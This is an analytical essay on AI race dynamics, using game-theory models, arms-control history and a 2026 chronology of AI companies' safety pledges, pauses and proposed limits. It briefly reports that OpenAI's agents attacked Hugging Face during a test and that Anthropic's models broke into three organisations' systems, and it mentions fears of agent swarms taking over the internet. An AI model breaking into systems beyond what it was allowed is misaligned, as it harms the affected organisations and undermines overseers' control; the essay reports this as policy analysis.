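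But both competitors have to believe in the danger. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 50 percent and the other thinks it is zero, the second still needs a d of at least 0.75 for the agreement to hold. The value of d also changes during a race. Competitors who think there is a one in three chance that somebody will win before the next round have a d of only 0.67. They could have kept to an agreement when the prize was far away, but they can't now unless they also fear a disaster.

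Verification matters because the formula assumes that each side notices cheating after one round. If detection takes two rounds, d² rather than d has to reach the limit, so the lowest workable d rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when the prize is far away, and from 0.75 to 0.87 when it is close. A late agreement therefore needs better verification than an early one, unless fear of disaster compensates.

### Restraint without a treaty

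Profit-seeking companies might slow down without any formal agreement if the danger were great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

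When the danger is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but it is stable for both firms to keep pace with safety knowledge. In between, both outcomes are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. For example, suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms do. Keeping pace with safety knowledge lowers each firm's annual profit growth by about 5 percentage points. Both firms are better off keeping pace if racing is as bad for them as a steady yearly risk of disaster above 5 percent.

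In this kind of equilibrium, the laggard races without pausing until it catches up, while the leader may go some way past the safe level and then stop. If companies behave this way, a laggard that keeps racing doesn't prove that restraint has failed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

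*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that the limits on how far competing firms push a technology get tighter as the technology becomes more dangerous. These results support waiting until the danger is clear, but only for firms that know how great the danger is. Waiting has another drawback in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because systems that are already ahead of safety knowledge stay dangerous during a pause. Firms that stop late may therefore have to live with the risk for a long time.

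### A pause gets harder to keep

Even a good agreement may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries that both keep acquiring computing power. If one secretly resumes research, the other has to notice and respond before the cheater catches up or takes the lead. More computing power makes secret research faster, so the time to respond shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement and the gap between their systems stays the same.

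In Gan's main example, one country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. The agreement fails 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months and the monitoring the two countries need costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it would make an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries did verified safety research during the pause, it could last about 25 months.

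The numbers come from assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last, but the problem is real. Gan applies the model to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is much longer than any of the periods above. A cap on new data centres would help, because growing computing power shortens the response time.

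Gan's model also weakens the argument that near parity makes late agreements easier. Equal rivals can more easily agree on what is fair, but each has more to fear if the other cheats. In the model, if the laggard had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

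### Why a long future can delay a deal

In the repeated game, a long future makes agreements easier to keep. Fearon points out that it can also make them harder to reach, because governments first have to choose between several possible deals. If they expect the deal to last for decades, better terms are worth a lot, and each may refuse to sign, hoping the other will concede.

Fearon's model has two possible deals, each worth 1 a year in total, but divided differently. Let g be how much more a country gets each year from its preferred deal, c₁ and c₂ what each country loses each year without a deal, and r the rate at which both discount the future. If they don't settle immediately, the average delay is

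g / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)).

Suppose g is 1 and both c₁ and c₂ are 5. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the average delay before signing is one year. At 5 percent it is two years, and at 2 percent it is five. Governments that care more about the future would therefore take longer to sign the deal, though they would find it easier to enforce.

A deadline can also push governments to agree. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, they made the key concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. A temporary AI agreement might also be quicker to reach than a permanent one, because each side would lose little by accepting slightly worse terms for a limited time. But the agreement would have to hold even though each side would be tempted to prepare for its end.

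Fearon thinks this explains part of the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American arms production forever and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. An American official who thinks China can't get enough chips might reason the same way. Fearon admits that the theory is less clear if governments can keep proposing compromises, and that a few historical examples are not a test of it.

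### What inspectors can see

Governments could avoid many arms races by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A deal is possible if each side can check compliance from outside, or if inspections can be intrusive enough to catch cheating without exposing important secrets.

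Before the Second World War, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship, which took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain didn't want anyone to discover how small its stocks of war material were. When inspectors went to Iraq after the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed them even though he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted to visit palaces and security offices where they could learn how he protected himself.

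Better inspection methods can make a deal possible late in a race. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range, used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

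AI combines features of battleships and armies. A large data centre is hard to hide, but the same building can serve customers or train a dangerous model. To find out which it is doing, an inspector might need to see software and research that the owner wants to keep from rivals. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party not to leak anything else.

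### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager find that sharing knowledge may work better than promising payments. A leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. Neither side needs perfect monitoring for this to work.

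When being first is very valuable, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a competitor far behind can't threaten the leader, while one close behind has a good chance of winning and won't settle for what the leader can safely share. If so, the best time for the deal could come in the middle of a race and pass quickly, since a single new model can nearly double the apparent gap.

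The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't use it for weapons. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, some critics argue that this arrangement has done more harm than good. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This danger seems greater with AI, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army.

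### From the Baruch Plan to the ABM Treaty

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements between governments since 1713. A few from the nuclear age show what governments could agree on at different stages of a race.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control every dangerous use of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later. Neither government would make the first concession, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

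There was plenty of early enthusiasm for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from this period that radical plans for it can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. But everybody already knew that the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its programme while the United States kept its bombs and its knowledge of how to make more. So even early in an arms race, it can be too late for an agreement to benefit from uncertainty about who will lead.

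Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, before anyone had taken nuclear weapons to the continent, though Argentina and Chile already had bases there staffed by their armed forces. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of Antarctica, but the treaty set those claims aside, so they could cooperate without first settling who owned what. Members can freely inspect each other's stations, which is easy to accept because the stations hold few military secrets. The treaty has held, but Antarctica also had little military value.

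The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union already had rockets that could have put bombs in orbit, but neither had done so, and missiles on land and in submarines were generally more useful. The treaty allows those missiles to pass through space and also allows spy satellites. When the Soviet Union tested a missile designed to travel part of the way around the Earth, the United States decided that it didn't break the treaty because it wouldn't complete an orbit. The treaty is evidence for reaching agreement before anybody has put nuclear weapons in a new place, but it may have lasted because nobody wanted to put them there very much.

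The nuclear race was well under way when the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and radioactive fallout from tests had frightened people around the world. An informal pause in testing had begun in 1958, but the Soviet Union ended it in 1961 with a large series of explosions, including the most powerful in history. According to Fearon, the two sides bargained for six years over a ban on all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections the Soviets would allow. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspectors and respond by resuming its own.

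The treaty reduced fallout, which was the visible danger, but barely slowed the race, because both countries kept improving their weapons through underground tests. AI companies could similarly respond to a public scandal by fixing only the harm that voters noticed.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, which the Soviet Union rejected. Eight years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made this agreement possible, because each country could by then count the other's launchers from space. But American satellites had already shown in 1961 that the feared Soviet lead in missiles didn't exist. The two countries had also become much more equal by 1972, whereas the 1964 freeze would have kept the Soviets far behind. Because both monitoring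 and the balance of forces changed, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

SALT I also limited launchers, which satellites could count. It didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which was more dangerous but which satellites couldn't see. The United States first tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. A ban on testing could have stopped them earlier, since each side could watch the other's test flights. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban with inspections that the Soviets were bound to reject, and the Soviets proposed a ban that allowed testing. Both countries later added thousands of warheads to their permitted missiles.

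Verification can get harder over time. Outsiders could observe missile tests, but once the tests were finished they couldn't easily tell what was inside a missile. AI may have the same problem. Training a leading model takes a large data centre and a lot of time, but the finished model fits on a few storage drives that somebody could copy in secret. Inspectors might be able to check a limit on training even when they can no longer check a limit on possessing finished models.

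The most durable part of SALT was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in 1972. It allowed each country only two sites for shooting down missiles, and later only one. Both had started to build these defences, but they were expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm them by firing more warheads. The large radars they needed also took years to build and were easy to see. The treaty held while neither side much wanted the defences it had given up. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against new, smaller nuclear powers.

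It also shows how governments respond to cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States said broke the treaty. It protested for years but didn't withdraw, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Patience worked, but only because one radar couldn't decide the Cold War. A government that suspected a rival of secretly automating AI research might not feel able to wait six years for the rival to comply.

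Political upheaval may also affect timing. Vaynman argues that governments often make agreements when upheaval leaves them unsure what a rival wants. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't negotiate, but one that sees an even chance of cheating may try a deal with strict monitoring. The INF Treaty came about while American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an AI agreement possible at any stage of the race, and negotiators would do well to have a draft ready.

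### Signing early and paying late

A conditional commitment is a promise to restrain yourself if a specified condition is met. Some take effect when the technology reaches a threshold. For example, a company might promise to stop training if its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Others take effect when rivals make the same promise or keep it. Both kinds are meant to let competitors agree while any sacrifice is still distant, and to require that sacrifice only if restraint turns out to be necessary.

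Suppose a company signs an agreement to stop if its models reach a certain threshold. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they will, and that stopping would then cost it 100. When it signs, the expected cost is 20, which it might accept to reassure regulators and recruits. If its models do reach the threshold, stopping costs the full 100, and by then the company may have investors and debts that it didn't have when it signed.

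Signing an agreement early doesn't make cheating less tempting later. In the repeated game, a company that signs when T is 5 will still face a T of 9 when the prize is close. Unless the agreement penalizes cheating, it mostly postpones the argument. A penalty of 4 would bring the temptation back to its early level, and a penalty of 6 would remove it. Companies and governments can use the time before the threshold to set up the inspections and courts needed to impose such a penalty.

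Threshold commitments can also fail because they set the wrong threshold. A limit on the computing power used in training becomes too loose if better methods can produce the same dangerous model with less. A limit on capability depends on how the model is tested. A promise that took effect at 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have applied to GPT-6 Astra when it ran with OpenAI's software, but not with the standard software. A company that would lose by stopping will prefer the software with which its model scores lower. It may also find out too late, as Anthropic says it did with an earlier acceleration.

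A company that promises to be careful only if its rivals are too won't have to be careful alone. But companies may disagree about who counts as a rival, and if each waits for the others to move first, none will. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Several of them haven't, including the United States and China, so it still wasn't in force almost thirty years later, though most countries had stopped testing anyway.

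The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set an easier condition. It took effect once 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's use of those chemicals had joined. Its first limits were modest, and governments tightened them as the science became clearer and companies developed substitutes. An AI agreement could similarly start when companies with most of the world's advanced chips had joined, so that one small developer couldn't block it. This would be riskier than it was for the ozone layer, where a country that stayed out did only a little extra damage. A single AI developer outside the agreement might be able to cause a disaster or overtake everyone inside it.

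Rivals' conduct can also release a company from a promise. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan didn't accept it. Japan refused, so the limit rose the next year. A clause like this makes signing safer, but it lets the least willing competitor set the limit for everyone. If the signatories can't see what that competitor is doing, a false rumour could release them all.

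Promises to stop if rivals do the same work best between competitors who race because they fear each other. A company could sincerely sign one while fear was its main reason for racing, and later find that its rivals had met the condition but that stopping would now do it too much harm.

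## What happened to the safety commitments AI companies made?

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI. At the time, it had no products to sell and no investors waiting for a return, so it gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has never decided that a rival met this condition. The condition is also hard to apply when several companies are almost level, because none of them is clearly going to finish first.

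Anthropic made a more detailed promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with existing models at level 2. A level 3 model might, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Each level required stronger safeguards than the last, and Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The promise applied whatever rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

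In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define level 4, including tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching level 3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not published those tests when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 text in October 2024, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. It had therefore changed the promise seven months before it would have applied, but anyone still relying on the 2023 version could have missed this because the change appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy and not in the main list of revisions.

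At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This should have been easier to keep than a promise by one company, because competitors had made the same promise. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

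In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so didn't add much to the danger. Anthropic had put a similar clause in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024.

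OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to succeeding. By 2025 OpenAI was saying it might relax its own safeguards if a rival was careless. The two promises don't strictly conflict, because the charter covered only careful rivals. The later clause can also reasonably be defended, since one company's safeguards do little good if an equally dangerous model is already available without them. But in Polborn's model, responding to careless rivals in this way makes careful players as reckless as the least careful one.

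### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. It would now stop for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense when AI was advancing so quickly and competitors were "blazing ahead".

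The new condition resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A weakness of the condition is that three companies within a few weeks of each other could all truthfully say they had no significant lead, and none would have to stop. Still, if Anthropic's managers no longer meant to keep the old promise, withdrawing it openly was more honest than leaving it in place.

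Anthropic still held models back after dropping the promise. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company kept Mythos from general release from February until June, and Amodei estimated in October that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### From asking for a brake to using one

By June both companies wanted a way to slow down together. Anthropic called for the option of a pause. A few days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year.

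In July 2026, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Inc. Russia. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow advanced AI if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Pachocki signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman had criticized a 2023 letter proposing a six-month pause, partly because it didn't explain where a pause was needed. The 2026 letter was easier for companies to support because it asked governments to develop a way to slow AI without saying when to use it. Its signers also included the kind of people AI companies compete hardest to hire.

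That summer OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Brockman also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own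 systems, so they are more like a response to those failures than the keeping of an earlier promise.

Altman wrote in September that older policies, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had focused mainly on releasing finished models, while companies now needed to make development and testing safe as well. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", an argument for why a training run will be safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. The companies had mostly promised to be careful about releasing models, but the trouble in 2026 began before release, which is the difficulty with early commitments that Collingridge described.

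In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier, even though he didn't think greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective choice. Participants in a race rarely describe a prisoner's dilemma so plainly. He added that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI.

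Amodei called for a slowdown six days later. He said he had changed his mind because using AI to build AI had sped up progress and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, which was the only one of his proposals that bound Anthropic immediately. He also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

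Amodei's view that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy. If a pause becomes more useful as models become more informative, then Anthropic's promise to pause was more useful in February 2026, when the company dropped it, than when the company made it. Amodei can reply that the old promise was unilateral and he wants a coordinated slowdown, but then the change is explained by what he expects rivals to do rather than by having better models to study.

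On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that it also gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. This permission may matter more than the promises, since rivals who meet to discuss slowing down have to worry about antitrust law.

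### A limit measured in perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki proposed limits that every developer would promise not to cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

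A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Suppose a test text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

A perfect model would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the scores below, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code. The last column converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

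| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity wouldn't become too loose as training methods improved. But perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its reasoning models.

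Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 800 for each. If one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other splits it into 800, their models score 0.8 and 1.0. With a limit of 0.9, only the first company would have to stop. Measuring the score per character would fix this problem, but companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

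Pachocki acknowledged several of these weaknesses. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and he didn't say exactly which milestone would lift a limit or who would check it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). At the time, no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal. OpenAI did give up some advantage by publishing its scores, because competitors can use them to see how far it has got. This openness also carries a risk, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close can make both sides less careful late in a race.

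### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Staff had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

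Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of pressure from investors, but fear of falling behind rivals would explain it just as well, because the law would make those rivals wait too.

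A wait of this kind has little effect now but would have a large one if AI research became very fast. Suppose each model must help build the next, and call each new model a round. If a round takes six months, a 14-day wait makes it about 8 percent longer. If a round takes a week, the same wait triples its length. However fast the AI worked, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait, and between four and six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Older models could keep working during each wait, so progress wouldn't stop completely.

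Amodei also paused the general release of some newer models and said this had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements.

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day. They want limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, and want companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it, and they ask every frontier developer to say the same. They give no figures, dates or means of enforcement. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", as NDTV Profit's *Sam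 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

The essay describes AI development as a commercial competition, a national competition and a shared human interest, and it supports continuing both competitions. It also complains that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI's position resembles that of a player in a stag hunt who is willing to hold back but afraid of doing it alone. In 2018 it had offered to help a careful rival finish first, but now it was asking its rivals to accept the same limits.

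### Why did Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic decided on the delay some time before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the company said in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". So whatever changed the company's mind after February had probably happened by late October.

Evidence of danger had grown by then. The summer's attacks had taken place, and Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It also estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained around 80 percent of the speed-up. METR published this on 5 November, after the decision, but Anthropic's managers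 could have seen much of the underlying data earlier. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Amodei says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. He could still have been alarmed by the general direction, but not enough to stop Anthropic from releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay and two more models on 9 November. He might answer that the next generation worries him more than the current one, which would also explain why he delayed pretraining in particular.

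Anthropic's commercial position had improved too. It had plenty of cash, and in late September it released the model that led the Intelligence Index. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had paused its most capable models in September and dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In February, Kaplan had objected that competitors were blazing ahead, but by October that was less true of OpenAI. Anthropic may have concluded that it had the lead its February policy required.

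*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. One of Anthropic's contracts for computing power, with SpaceX's AI business, costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Six weeks would cost about $4.3 billion at that rate, though Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers while pretraining waits. Any lost sales would come later, when the delayed model would otherwise have been on the market.

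Expected regulation explains the essay better than the delay. The midterm elections were on 3 November, after the prospectus, and Lotz wrote at the end of the month that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Anthropic's proposals had also become stricter. In October it was promoting a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. By 30 November Amodei wanted government testing, power to block models that exceeded set thresholds, and freedom for states to go further in most areas. The election may have contributed to this change, but criticism was probably part of the reason too, because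 Anthropic had promised within days of the draft leaking to revise the language on state laws.

Concern for its reputation could explain how Anthropic presented the delay. Before the listing, Anthropic included the delay among the risks to investors, and eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. Anthropic had also told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to be careful and to want its rivals to be careful too.

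Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Anthropic hadn't advertised its caution before the listing, when it was trying to sell shares. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't mainly seeking credit, because American securities law restricts what companies can say during an initial public offering.

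The most likely explanation is that Anthropic saw more danger and thought its competitive position was strong enough to let it respond. It held back Mythos when it believed it was several months ahead, and it delayed pretraining when it had a leading model and its main American rival had slowed down. Neither decision shows what it would do if it were behind. If Anthropic extends the delay even after a competitor overtakes it before January, that would be much better evidence that danger alone can make it stop.

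### Can anybody check?

Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches argues that they therefore can't tell whether the company is keeping its word. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough and which projects count as safety research during the 14 days. Some projects may serve both safety and capability, such as a new model that helps researchers find out why an older one fails.

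Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus. An embedded evaluator could compare the planned and actual start dates, check records of which research jobs used a new model, and tell rivals only whether Anthropic had complied. But the essay doesn't assign anyone to check the 14-day wait, and Mowshowitz notes that evaluators still lack full access.

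### Who gains from a slowdown?

Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so small developers would be exempt until they got close to it. A company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests and resident evaluators, while a challenger would face similar costs with much less money. After the Chinese open model Kimi K3 was released, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that models like it could undermine the leading companies' business, according to Inc. Russia. Rules that made such models harder to build would help OpenAI financially even if they were justified. Altman has said that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for leaving AI in the hands of a few companies.

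The effect on challengers would depend on the rule, though. Mandatory tests add a fixed cost, which hurts small companies most. A limit on capability would help challengers, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait while they caught up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company behind the frontier with the same rule could use a new model immediately. If Amodei only wanted to protect Anthropic's lead, he could have asked for the tests and left out the limit.

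Agreeing on a limit could also break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public, but the Court rejected this defence. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument. They have more freedom to agree on technical safety standards than on how fast to develop products. This may be why Altman thinks they can begin without an exemption, while Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. The White House's encouragement makes a federal lawsuit less likely, but it isn't an exemption passed by Congress, and states or private companies could still sue.

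### What if China keeps going?

Chinese developers haven't promised to match Anthropic's delay, and the US-China dialogue hasn't produced any limit on training. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of such a lead, which the United States can absorb once. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to each new frontier model, so the lost time would add up, though each wait would slow progress by less than its full length because researchers could keep using older models.

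Amodei proposes chip controls, which would slow China down as well. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies paused. If he is right, a slowdown would shrink the American lead but would not necessarily put China ahead. Altman wrote in September that no amount of competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness.

Part of the delay may even protect the American lead. If Chinese spies copied a new model's weights, Anthropic would immediately lose its advantage in that model, no matter how quickly it had trained it. Spending six weeks making the weights harder to steal could therefore save more time than it takes. This argument applies only to the security half of the delay, and only if the new protections can stop a government that badly wants the model.
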